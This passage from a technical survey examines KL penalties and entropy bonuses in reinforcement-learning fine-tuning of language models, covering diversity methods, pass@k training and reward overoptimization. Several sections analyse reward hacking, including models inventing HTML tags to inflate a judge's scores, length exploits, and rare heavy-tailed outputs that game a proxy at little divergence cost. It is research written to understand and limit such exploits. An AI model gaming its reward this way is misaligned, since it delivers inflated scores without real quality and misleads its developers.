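A weak penalty also does little to stop a model from drifting away from the optimal policy π*, since a policy π falls short of the best regularized objective by only β KL(π‖π*). Suppose π* divides its probability equally between two correct answers. A policy that always gives the same one falls short by β log 2, which is about 0.0007 at β = 0.001. Chance differences between batches can easily outweigh this loss. A penalty that applies only among correct answers could be stronger without lowering accuracy.

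An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows this kind of drift. They prompted the language model Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties between β = 0.001 and β = 0.03, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model produced more often.

The exact optimum would have kept the original model's odds between the two numbers. Runs that stopped producing 2 therefore favored the other number more than the optimum would have, and runs that settled on 2 favored the number the original model was less likely to produce. The optimizer must have caused at least part of the collapse.

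### Methods that replace the reverse KL

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies the reverse KL as a primary cause of lost variety. It reports that, after training, models solved only about 85 percent of the problems they could solve before. But this happened both with a reverse-KL penalty and with no KL penalty, so the reverse KL cannot be the only cause.

DPH-RL first samples several answers to each training prompt from the original model and sorts the prompts by how often that model succeeds. On hard prompts, training maximizes reward without a penalty. On prompts the model has already mastered, training drops the reward and minimizes either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original model, using a stored correct answer for each prompt. On mathematics and database-query tasks, DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO.

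This comparison changes more than the divergence, since it also removes the penalty from hard prompts and the reward from easy ones. When a divergence from the reference is the only term, the exact optimum is the reference itself, whichever direction the divergence takes. The direction can then affect only how training gets there. (Keeping only correct stored answers does move the target slightly, towards the reference's correct answers.)

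That effect on training can be large. Suppose the reference gives an answer 30 percent of the time, but the policy now gives it only 0.1 percent of the time. The forward KL's gradient with respect to the answer's log-odds is then about 50 times as large as the reverse KL's. The answer is also likely to be missing from the samples used to estimate the reverse KL. A set of 32 answers from the policy will include it only about 3 percent of the time, whereas samples from the reference contain it regularly. Li and colleagues describe their method as rehearsal, which fits this explanation better than it fits a claim about the optimum.

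Comparisons labelled "reverse KL" also need checking, because the k3 estimate commonly used in GRPO's loss produces a forward-KL gradient when the policy makes a single choice. Even so, the estimate is computed from the policy's own samples, which rarely include an answer the policy has almost stopped giving.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame the reverse KL for collapse. They argue that GRPO implicitly minimizes a reverse KL towards a target proportional to exp(r/β), with β approaching zero, and that this target contains only the single highest-reward response. But when several responses tie for the highest reward, maximizing reward alone doesn't favor any of them. The objective then allows collapse but doesn't require it, and the outcome depends on the optimizer.

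DMPO adds a second loss to GRPO's. For each group of sampled responses, it computes target probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). The added loss is the squared difference between these targets and the policy's relative probabilities within the group. It is presented as an approximation to the forward KL, but squared error is the same whichever set is subtracted from the other, so the method does not compare the two directions of KL.

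DMPO also changes the target distribution by leaving out the reference model. Two sampled responses with the same reward should therefore receive equal weight, even if one was much rarer under the reference model. This change would make the optimal policy more varied whichever divergence training minimizes.

DMPO applies the equal weights to the average log probability per token so that long responses are not at a disadvantage. Two 100-token responses with average log probabilities of −0.5 and −0.6 have odds of 1.1 to 1 by this measure, but the policy produces the first about 22,000 times as often as the second. A policy can therefore match the group's target probabilities closely and still produce some responses far more often than others.

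*Beyond Mode Collapse* tests DMPO on hard combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. The score compares each solution with one from a strong heuristic solver. DMPO scored 43.9 percent on text problems, compared with 40.1 percent for GRPO, and 43.1 percent on image problems, compared with 38.4 percent. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0 percent. These scores measure the quality of solutions, so they support the claim about variety only indirectly.

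### Raising the reward of rarer good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target directly, by changing the reward. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, and every good answer y receives

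r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

A good answer gets a larger bonus if it is rarer under the reference policy. Putting the reward with this bonus into the exponential formula cancels π_ref(y), so at the reverse-KL optimum every good answer y has the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), where z is a fixed answer.

Suppose the reference gives one correct answer 15 percent of the time, a second correct answer 1 percent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for either correct answer, the optimal policy gives the first answer 94 percent of the time and the second 6 percent. MARA raises the second answer's reward to 1.27, and the optimal policy then gives each about half the time. At β = 0.001, an increase of only 0.0027 is needed.

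For good answers, MARA cancels the part of the KL penalty that favours answers the reference policy makes likely, so only the entropy bonus affects how probability is divided among them. Worse answers still face the full penalty.

This has a drawback for text, because the reference's preference for natural wording disappears above the threshold. If a thousand clumsy versions of an answer all count as good, the optimal policy gives each one the same probability as the natural version. Training may never reach this optimum, since the policy learns only from responses it samples. For the same reason, MARA cannot raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in a batch.

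In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both almost equally often while still following the format. MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and gave more varied answers, with either forward or reverse KL.

To test prompts with no single right answer, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts, using a learned reward model. They sampled ten responses to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a different reward model. The MARA runs used an RLOO-style algorithm (RLOO is a relative of GRPO).

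| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gain in test reward is encouraging, since the second reward model played no part in training. The evidence for greater variety is weaker. The standard error on the number of distinct kinds of answer is about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's advantage over RLOO could be due to chance. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the responses are in meaning, did not improve over RLOO by more than the margin of error. The forward-KL version did best, but the table includes no forward-KL run without MARA, so we can't separate the effect of the divergence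 from that of the new reward.

MARA was also tested on a program that designs molecules. Each run could evaluate 10,000 candidates for predicted binding to a target protein, ease of synthesis and other properties. On one task, the average number of different molecules scoring above 0.80 was 6,569 for the baseline and 6,834 with MARA. Above a stricter threshold of 0.85, the average rose from 1,614 to 1,796, but this gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (407 for the baseline and 210 for MARA). Structural diversity did not consistently improve. On a second task, MARA found more molecules above 0.85 than the baseline at the main setting (1,235 against 1,098) but fewer when the weight on the reward was doubled (1,404 against 1,488). MARA's advantage in molecule design is therefore small and depends on the settings.

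### Training for pass@k

A trainer can also reward a set of attempts instead of each attempt separately. For right-or-wrong rewards, the KL-regularized pass@k objective on one prompt is

1 − (1 − p)^k − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where p is the policy's success rate. Raising p slightly increases the first part at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). When p is close to 1, this rate is close to zero, because one of the k attempts will almost certainly succeed already.

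Matrenok and colleagues show that the optimal policy still has the usual exponential form, but with a different effective β for each prompt:

β_eff = β / ( k(1 − p*)^(k−1) )

The optimal success rate p* appears on the right because the value of further success depends on how often the policy already succeeds. To find it, one solves

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β ( logit(p*) − logit(q) )

where q is the reference's success rate. This equation has exactly one solution when q is strictly between 0 and 1. Ordinary single-answer training with β_eff on each prompt has exactly the same optimum as pass@k training. The table gives the solutions for β = 0.1.

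| Reference success rate | Optimal success rate, k = 1 | Optimal success rate, k = 4 | β_eff, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 0.9999 | 0.90 | 28 |
| 0.5 | over 0.9999 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.077 |

With k = 4, the optimal policy stays very close to the reference on a prompt that the reference already solves 90 percent of the time. On the prompt that the reference solves once in 100 attempts, the policy changes a great deal, but much less than under ordinary training, because the effective penalty is more than twice the ordinary one. At this β, the effective penalty falls below the ordinary one only on prompts that the reference solves less than about once in 37,000 attempts. Training for pass@4 thus shifts the emphasis towards hard prompts mainly by changing the policy less on easy ones.

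On most of these prompts, the ordinary optimum's pass@4 is at least as high as the pass@4 optimum's. On the one-in-100 prompt, the ordinary optimum's is almost 1 and the pass@4 optimum's is 0.94. But the pass@4 optimum has a KL divergence of 1.7 nats instead of 4.6, so it changes the model less for a similar chance of solving the problem in four attempts. Because a neural network shares parameters between prompts, this smaller change may preserve abilities that harder training would damage.

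The pass@k objective gives every response to a prompt the same β_eff, so correct answers keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy, whereas MARA evens out their probabilities. On easy prompts, much of the variety that remains consists of wrong answers.

Matrenok and colleagues turned the formula into a training method called KAPPO. Before training, it samples 30 reference answers to each prompt to estimate q and solves the equation. It then changes either β or the scale of the reward for each prompt. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on mathematics problems and tested them on the 2026 AIME competition. The gains from ordinary training were largest with one attempt and shrank with more. Training for k = 2 or k = 4 usually gave a smaller gain with one attempt but overtook ordinary training with more attempts. The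 Qwen model showed the same pattern on difficult programming problems, where the reward was based on the share of tests passed.

KAPPO also matched a dedicated pass@k method, PKPO, on validation problems. PKPO needs at least k new answers per prompt at each step, whereas a version of KAPPO needs only one. Sampling the reference answers took about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run.

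The estimates are least reliable on hard prompts, where the 30 samples often contain no correct answer. If the samples contain no correct answer on a prompt that the reference solves once in 100 attempts, KAPPO with k = 4 and β = 0.1 multiplies the reward by 4 instead of the correct 0.46. If they contain one correct answer, the multiplier is 0.36. More reference samples would help most on these prompts. But on a prompt the reference solves once in a million attempts, even thousands of samples would usually contain no correct answer.

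## When staying close to the reference is the aim

An engineer sometimes wants the final policy to differ from the reward maximizer. The training reward may be accurate only for the kind of text the reference model writes, or the reference may have skills that the reward does not measure. The policy may also have to act alongside people whose habits the reference has learned. In these cases, annealing β to zero would remove a useful penalty.

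### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Training against a proxy reward often improves true quality at first and then makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To measure it without paying for thousands of human judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

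Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and let a and b be constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller b in the reinforcement-learning formula, so their gold scores peaked at a larger d and a higher value. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fit the data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

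Proxy error that is independent of the true reward would not by itself produce the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus such an error, then exp(proxy/β) is exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). As long as both factors have finite averages, the KL-regularized optimum favours high true reward exactly as much as it would with a perfect proxy. The error only increases the KL divergence and inflates the proxy score. Gao and colleagues make a similar argument about selecting responses by score, and infer that the errors in their own proxies must have an unusual distribution or some other relation to the true reward.

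They also tried several weights for a KL penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised proxy scores but did not improve gold scores. It only made the gold score level off earlier on the same curve, which they compare to early stopping. They therefore set β to zero in their other experiments, but warn that the penalty's effect could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

This agrees with the earlier result that, with exact gradients, stopping training early has the same effect as a KL penalty. The stopping point still matters a great deal when the gold score eventually falls. Someone who can measure true quality during training can stop at the peak without using a KL penalty. Otherwise, they must choose β or the number of steps in advance, and a penalty then has the advantage that extra training does not move the policy far past its regularized optimum.

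Methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic curve in d did about as well as the formula.

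### How much divergence the preference data can support

The best KL divergence depends on how much the trainer knows about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons M. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all possible responses suits a given prompt. With an average divergence of at most K, the true reward can rise by at most

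σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with K is the square-root relation derived earlier for normally distributed rewards. The other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and we can't learn about any other responses from the data. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. The expected value of the best draw grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

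The data therefore can't support further gains from a divergence much beyond log(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log(pM) by only 2.3 nats. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on reward by 37 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the reference and selected among them, either by best-of-n or by weighting each response by exp(proxy/β). With the smallest proxy, curves in √(log M) and log M explained 99.2 and 99.0 percent of the variation in the best gold score, too close to tell which is right. Curves in √M and M fitted much worse. With the larger proxies, the √(log M) curve fitted best when the labels had no noise.

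No policy was trained in these tests. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a divergence from the reference of about 8 nats, and every candidate is text that the reference produces fairly readily. A policy trained for thousands of steps can reach strange text that would never appear in such a sample, and the proxy may be least accurate on that text.

### What a penalty does in training runs

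Ackermann and colleagues, whose work on resetting the reference appeared earlier, also compared training with and without a KL penalty under three kinds of reward. One was a learned reward model for general instructions. The other two scored answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either a small language model as a judge or a program that checks the answer. Their alternative, gradient regularization, has no reference model and penalizes the squared size of the objective's gradient. The table gives win rates against reference responses for the learned reward and true accuracy for the mathematics problems.

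| Training | Learned reward, 3B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The judge often gave high scores to bad answers even though it had access to the correct one. Ackermann and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, models added extra brackets and invented HTML tags that raised their scores from the judge, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. A KL penalty prevented this collapse. With the answer-checking program, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points, which is consistent with the gains Mittal and colleagues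 got from lower values of β on checkable mathematics.

These results support using a KL penalty when a policy can exploit the reward. Gradient regularization did better in every column, though, so staying close to the reference isn't the only defence. Resetting the reference worked well for summarization but gave mixed results with the learned reward. It scored slightly above a fixed reference at 0.5 billion parameters, slightly below at 1.5 billion and 3.6 points below at 3 billion.

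*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge". A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in response to a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward, so the paper recommends correcting the reward for its uncertainty instead.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

KL divergence grows in proportion to how often a policy departs from the reference, but only with the logarithm of how rare the new outputs were under the reference. A policy can therefore occasionally produce outputs that are extremely rare under the reference while adding little to the divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this makes the penalty ineffective when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying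 exponential function of x.

Suppose that under the reference, the error in the reward exceeds M with probability 1/M², for every M above 1. It then exceeds one million once in 10^12 responses. Let a new policy produce such responses with probability 0.001 and otherwise behave like the reference. Its divergence is

0.001 log( 0.001/10^−12 ) + 0.999 log 0.999 = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats

The expected proxy reward rises by at least about 1,000, and by about 2,000 if the errors above one million keep their relative frequencies. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.002.

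Raising β does not solve the problem. A policy that produces errors above one billion with probability 0.000001 gains the same 2,000 at a divergence of 0.00003 nats. A policy can obtain any gain at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero by producing ever rarer outputs.

When the reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, the normalizer Z is infinite at every β, so the formula for the regularized optimum does not apply. The soft value β log Z is also infinite, so the objective has no finite maximum.

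Errors with an exponential tail are a borderline case. If the error exceeds x with probability exp(−x/s), Z is finite only when β is greater than s. The expected error under the optimal policy is then sβ/(β − s), compared with s under the reference. This is 2s at β = 2s and 11s at β = 1.1s, so a modest reduction in β can make the penalty useless. Normally distributed errors have lighter tails, so Z is finite at every positive β.

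In the heavy-tailed example, true quality hardly changes. Only one response in a thousand is different, so if quality lies between 0 and 1, its average falls by at most 0.001. The average proxy score rises enormously with no matching improvement in quality, but real harm follows only if a single bad response can do great damage. More generally, by Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2). A KL of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 0.1. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the change, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went up to 10 nats.

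Light tails do not guarantee a good result if errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. Yet almost all of the very highest proxy scores belong to responses in this middle range with large positive errors, and selecting harder for high proxy scores can never raise expected quality much above 1.

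Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They examined the scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and most of the results were consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 1.9 above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1 percent of the time would raise expected reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 nats.

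The search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it does not rule out rarer and larger errors. A reward with a fixed upper limit, such as the right-or-wrong reward in RLVR, avoids the problem because it keeps Z finite. But clipping a reward can introduce an error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading program that must account for huge losses.

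### References that learned by imitation

A reference policy often stands in for people whose behaviour its designers trust. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argued in 2024 that a policy can stay close to a learned imitator of these people without staying close to the people themselves. An imitator with limited data is uncertain what they would do in an unfamiliar situation, so a good one gives some probability to many behaviours, including simple ones they would never choose.

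Suppose that in a new situation, the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that people would repeat one simple action forever. A policy that repeats this action diverges from the imitator by at most log 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats over an episode of any length. After a few repetitions, the imitator assigns a high probability to the hypothesis and therefore to the next repetition, so later steps add almost nothing. If real people would take that action one time in ten at each step, the policy's divergence from them would be 2.3 nats per step, or 23,000 nats over 10,000 steps.

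The argument applies most clearly to an ideal Bayesian predictor, and a language model only roughly approximates one. Adding human data helps where the data are plentiful, but a policy that earns reward by reaching unfamiliar situations can still find some where the imitator's predictions are uncertain. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which would rule out actions the demonstrator might not take, and not only those to which the imitator assigns low probability.

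### Chi-squared penalties

A penalty that grows faster for rare outputs offers more protection. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a)²/π_ref(a) − 1

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π_ref under the policy, while the reverse KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. For the policy with errors above one million, the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000,000 and the KL divergence is 0.02. For the policy that repeats one action forever, the chi-squared divergence can be as high as 999,999, compared with 13.8 for the KL divergence.

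With this penalty, the regularized optimum becomes

π*(a) = π_ref(a) max( 0, 1 + (r(a) − λ)/(2β) )

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Reward now raises probability linearly instead of exponentially. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most √(χ² × the variance of the error under the reference), so a finite variance is enough for protection.

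Errors that exceed M with probability 1/M² narrowly fail this condition, because their variance is infinite. Errors that exceed M with probability 1/M³ have a variance of 0.75. They still make Z infinite under a KL penalty, but under a chi-squared penalty they can raise the objective by at most 0.1875/β, or 1.9 at β = 0.1.

The chi-squared penalty's stronger protection also makes useful discoveries harder to keep. Suppose the reference answers a problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts and β = 0.1. With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal success rate is 0.96 under the reverse KL but only 0.006 under the chi-squared penalty. The divergence depends only on probabilities, so it penalizes a rare correct answer as much as an equally rare exploit.

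In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed combining chi-squared and KL penalties when fitting a policy to preferences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed measuring chi-squared divergence over the states and actions that a policy visits. This addresses a further weakness of penalizing actions alone, which is that a small change in an early action can lead to a very different outcome.

### Keeping earlier skills

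A model that learns a new task may lose its ability at an old one, and a KL penalty can limit this forgetting even when the new reward is perfectly accurate. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tested this with three Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. During the chat stage, the penalty applied only to a store of up to 512 mathematics prompts, and the reference was the model at the end of the mathematics stage.

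The paper proposes a correctness-conditioned penalty, β KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺), which compares the policy and the reference only on correct answers. Here π⁺ is the policy's distribution over answers, given that the answer is correct, and π_ref⁺ is the same for the reference. If the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, the optimal policy always answers correctly and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers. With an ordinary KL penalty, the optimal policy's success rate stays below 1, as the earlier formula shows.

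To compare models, the paper rescales the scores. For each mathematics test, it computes

100 × (score − score without a penalty) / (score before chat training − score without a penalty)

and averages the results over three tests. A value of 100 means the model kept all its mathematical ability, 0 means it forgot as much as the model trained without a penalty, and a negative value means it forgot more. The table also gives average accuracy on the original scale, in brackets.

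| Penalty on mathematics prompts | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 100 (45.9%) | 100 (58.6%) | 100 (69.8%) |
| None | 0 (4.1%) | 0 (35.0%) | 0 (56.0%) |
| Reverse KL | 68 (34.4%) | 26 (41.2%) | −340 (23.6%) |
| Forward KL | 71 (35.8%) | 73 (52.1%) | 45 (62.3%) |
| Correctness-conditioned KL | 72 (36.4%) | 75 (52.5%) | 46 (62.2%) |

Reverse KL did fail at 4 billion parameters, where it left average accuracy at less than half of what it was without a penalty. But the rescaling exaggerates the failure. On one test, chat training without a penalty lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points, so each further point lost counts as 18 points on the new scale.

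The exact objective does not explain this, because the mathematics prompts carry no reward during chat training, and without a reward both directions of KL have the same optimum. The researchers tuned β only at 1.7 billion parameters, choosing 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL, which was the smallest value they tried for reverse KL. The reverse penalty may therefore have been poorly weighted at 4 billion parameters. Forward KL also has the advantage it had in DPH-RL, since stored answers from the reference can restore ones the policy no longer produces.

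The correctness-conditioned penalty preserved about as much mathematical ability as ordinary forward KL. Its advantage was clearer in learning chat, where the smallest model improved as much as it did without a penalty. With forward KL, the same model improved 93 percent as much.

The theorem about its optimum does not explain why it preserved accuracy. On prompts without a reward, a model could be correct only once in a thousand attempts and still incur no penalty, as long as its correct answers came in the right proportions. The training method differs slightly from this exact penalty. It subtracts a correction based on the policy's own correct answers, and the correction disappears when none of eight sampled answers is correct. The model then learns to imitate the stored correct answers, which raises its accuracy. This happened for 16 percent of the prompt groups at 0.6 billion parameters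 and 3 percent at 4 billion.

Shenfeld and colleagues also reported that forgetting increases with the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Training on a policy's own samples favours solutions close to the original model, so it can limit forgetting without a KL penalty. Suppose the original model answers correctly half the time. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the original proportions among correct answers, and its divergence from the original model is log 2 = 0.69 nats. If a model is instead trained to always give one particular correct answer, which the original model gave 1 percent of the time, the divergence is 4.6 nats.

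All the models in the Qwen3 experiment trained on their own chat responses, but the smallest lost nearly all its mathematical ability when trained without a penalty. A small divergence on chat prompts does not guarantee a small divergence on mathematics prompts, because both depend on the same parameters. Forgetting was much milder in the largest model, so whether a separate penalty is worthwhile depends on the model as well as the tasks. The penalty also slows training. At 0.6 billion parameters, the first step took 323 seconds with the correctness-conditioned penalty and 205 seconds without a penalty.

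### Fitting other people's conventions

Sometimes a policy's success depends on what people expect. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each earns 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Two copies of a program that learn by playing each other can settle on either side. If people keep left 95 percent of the time, a program that has learned to keep right will do badly with them, however well it does with its own copy.

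A KL penalty towards human behaviour can determine which side the copies drive on. Suppose both copies are penalized for departing from the reference (0.95, 0.05), and each must be optimal against the other. At β = 0.2, the only shared policy that meets this condition keeps left more than 99.9 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, a second stable solution appears in which both almost always keep right, because the reward for matching the other driver outweighs the penalty. Annealing β to zero during self-play can therefore lose the human convention unless training starts near it.

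Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move at the same time and must cooperate to win territory. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent to play it through self-play, without human data. Its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. The result suggests that Diplomacy, like the driving example, has more than one stable way to play.

Jacob and colleagues introduced a search method called piKL that keeps play close to human play. It starts from a model that imitates human moves and gives each player i the policy

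π_i(a) ∝ π_human,i(a) exp( Q_i(a)/β )

where Q_i(a) is the expected score of move a against the other players' current policies. The policies affect one another's scores, so the method updates them repeatedly.

Suppose the imitator makes a certain blunder 5 percent of the time, and the blunder lowers the expected score by 0.5. At β = 0.1, the formula reduces its frequency to about one time in 2,800. If two sound moves differ in expected score by only 0.01, the policy still chooses between them in nearly the same ratio as humans do. The penalty thus preserves human habits when the choice barely affects the score and allows the policy to correct serious mistakes. In Diplomacy without messages between players, the method predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and played much better. In chess and Go, a related search method both predicted human moves more accurately than imitation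 alone and played better.

A later system by Bakhtin and colleagues combined this kind of search with reinforcement learning. It modelled other players with a range of β values, since some people follow habit more closely than others, and chose its own moves with a small β. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 humans. Both averaged higher scores than every human who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third under a rating model. Because the tournament tested complete agents, we can't tell from it how much of their success came from the penalty. The incompatibility of the agent trained only by self-play is more direct evidence that human conventions mattered.

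This reason for a penalty is weaker in two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees at least the game's value on average against any opponent, so a program can play well without knowing human conventions. Knowing them may still help it exploit human mistakes.

### What the reference must get right

A penalty guards against a reward exploit only if the exploit is rare under the reference. In the earlier example of a worthless answer that earns 0.5 too much, a fixed reference at β = 0.1 kept the answer rare because the original model gave it only one time in a million. If the reference gave it 5 percent of the time, the optimal policy would give it 89 percent of the time.

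Needlessly long answers are a common exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more strongly on simple features such as length. A tight penalty can therefore steer a policy towards exploits that were already common in the reference policy's outputs, and a better reward addresses those more directly.

The optimal policy also keeps any fault of the reference that the reward does not penalize. If 5 percent of the reference's responses contain a false claim and the claim does not change the reward, then 5 percent of the optimal policy's responses contain one too, at every β. If a false claim lowers the reward by 0.2, the rate falls to 4.1 percent at β = 1 and 0.7 percent at β = 0.1. A trainer who chooses a large β because the reward is unreliable is therefore relying on the reference to be sound in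 the respects that the reward does not measure.

To retain an old skill, the trainer needs prompts that represent it, since a penalty on chat prompts alone may not preserve mathematics. An ordinary KL penalty on those prompts preserves the old model's mistakes along with its skills. The correctness-conditioned version allows the mistakes to change, but it requires a way to recognize correct answers, which is harder to find for tone or general helpfulness than for mathematics.

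For conventions, the reference must describe the people the policy will interact with. Suppose a program with the reference (0.95, 0.05) is used in a country where everyone keeps right. At β = 0.5, it would still keep left 72 percent of the time, even with perfect information about how the other drivers behave. At β = 0.1, it would keep left less than 0.1 percent of the time.

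## What an entropy bonus buys and what it costs

Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus does not keep the policy close to a reference policy, so it needs a different justification. Researchers claim three benefits: wider exploration, a smoother optimization problem, and greater robustness. The first two are useful only during training, so annealing β to zero need not sacrifice them. Only robustness requires the finished policy to stay random.

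### Wider exploration

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from the actions that the policy samples, so a policy that becomes nearly deterministic too early stops collecting information about other actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent starts at (0, 0) and must reach (3, 0), but a wall at x = 2 stretches from y = −2 to y = 2. A single move can carry the agent past either end of the wall. The agent receives a reward for getting closer to the goal, 500 for reaching it and −200 for hitting the wall.

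PPO without an entropy bonus settled in front of the wall, where the reward for progress is high. Its actions then became less varied, so it was less and less likely to try going round. Soft actor-critic, with β = 0.2, found the way round and scored about 502. Once the agent has found that route, the randomness is no longer necessary and could make it hit the wall.

Entropy is also a crude way to explore, because it spreads attempts regardless of what the agent already knows. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed how badly this can work with their problem that has one unknown action.

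### A smoother optimization problem

Randomness smooths an objective by averaging over nearby actions. Suppose an action is a number, and the reward is 1 if that number is within 0.1 of zero and 0 otherwise. A policy that samples from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05 almost never earns the reward, so a small change to the mean makes no detectable difference. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy succeeds 2.2 percent of the time, and moving the mean towards zero raises that figure. However, the wider policy has a lower maximum success rate. With the mean at zero, it succeeds 16 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the narrow policy.

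In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) separated this effect from exploration and from noisy gradients. Their agent started in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a good reward in one neighbouring corner and a better one in the other. They computed the gradient exactly, so it took every action into account and contained no sampling error. About 25 percent of random starting policies still ended at the worse corner, but none did with an entropy bonus whose weight fell during training.

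The trap arises because a step towards the better corner is worth little if the policy then turns back. Suppose such a step is currently worth 0.2 less than a step towards the worse corner. Plain gradient ascent keeps making it less likely. An entropy bonus at β = 0.1 makes it more likely whenever its probability is below 12 percent, so the later steps can improve.

This is consistent with the earlier result that exact natural policy gradient reaches a reward maximizer without any penalty. Ahmed and colleagues used ordinary gradient ascent, which barely changes a policy that is nearly deterministic, and they note that natural-gradient methods are better suited to such flat regions.

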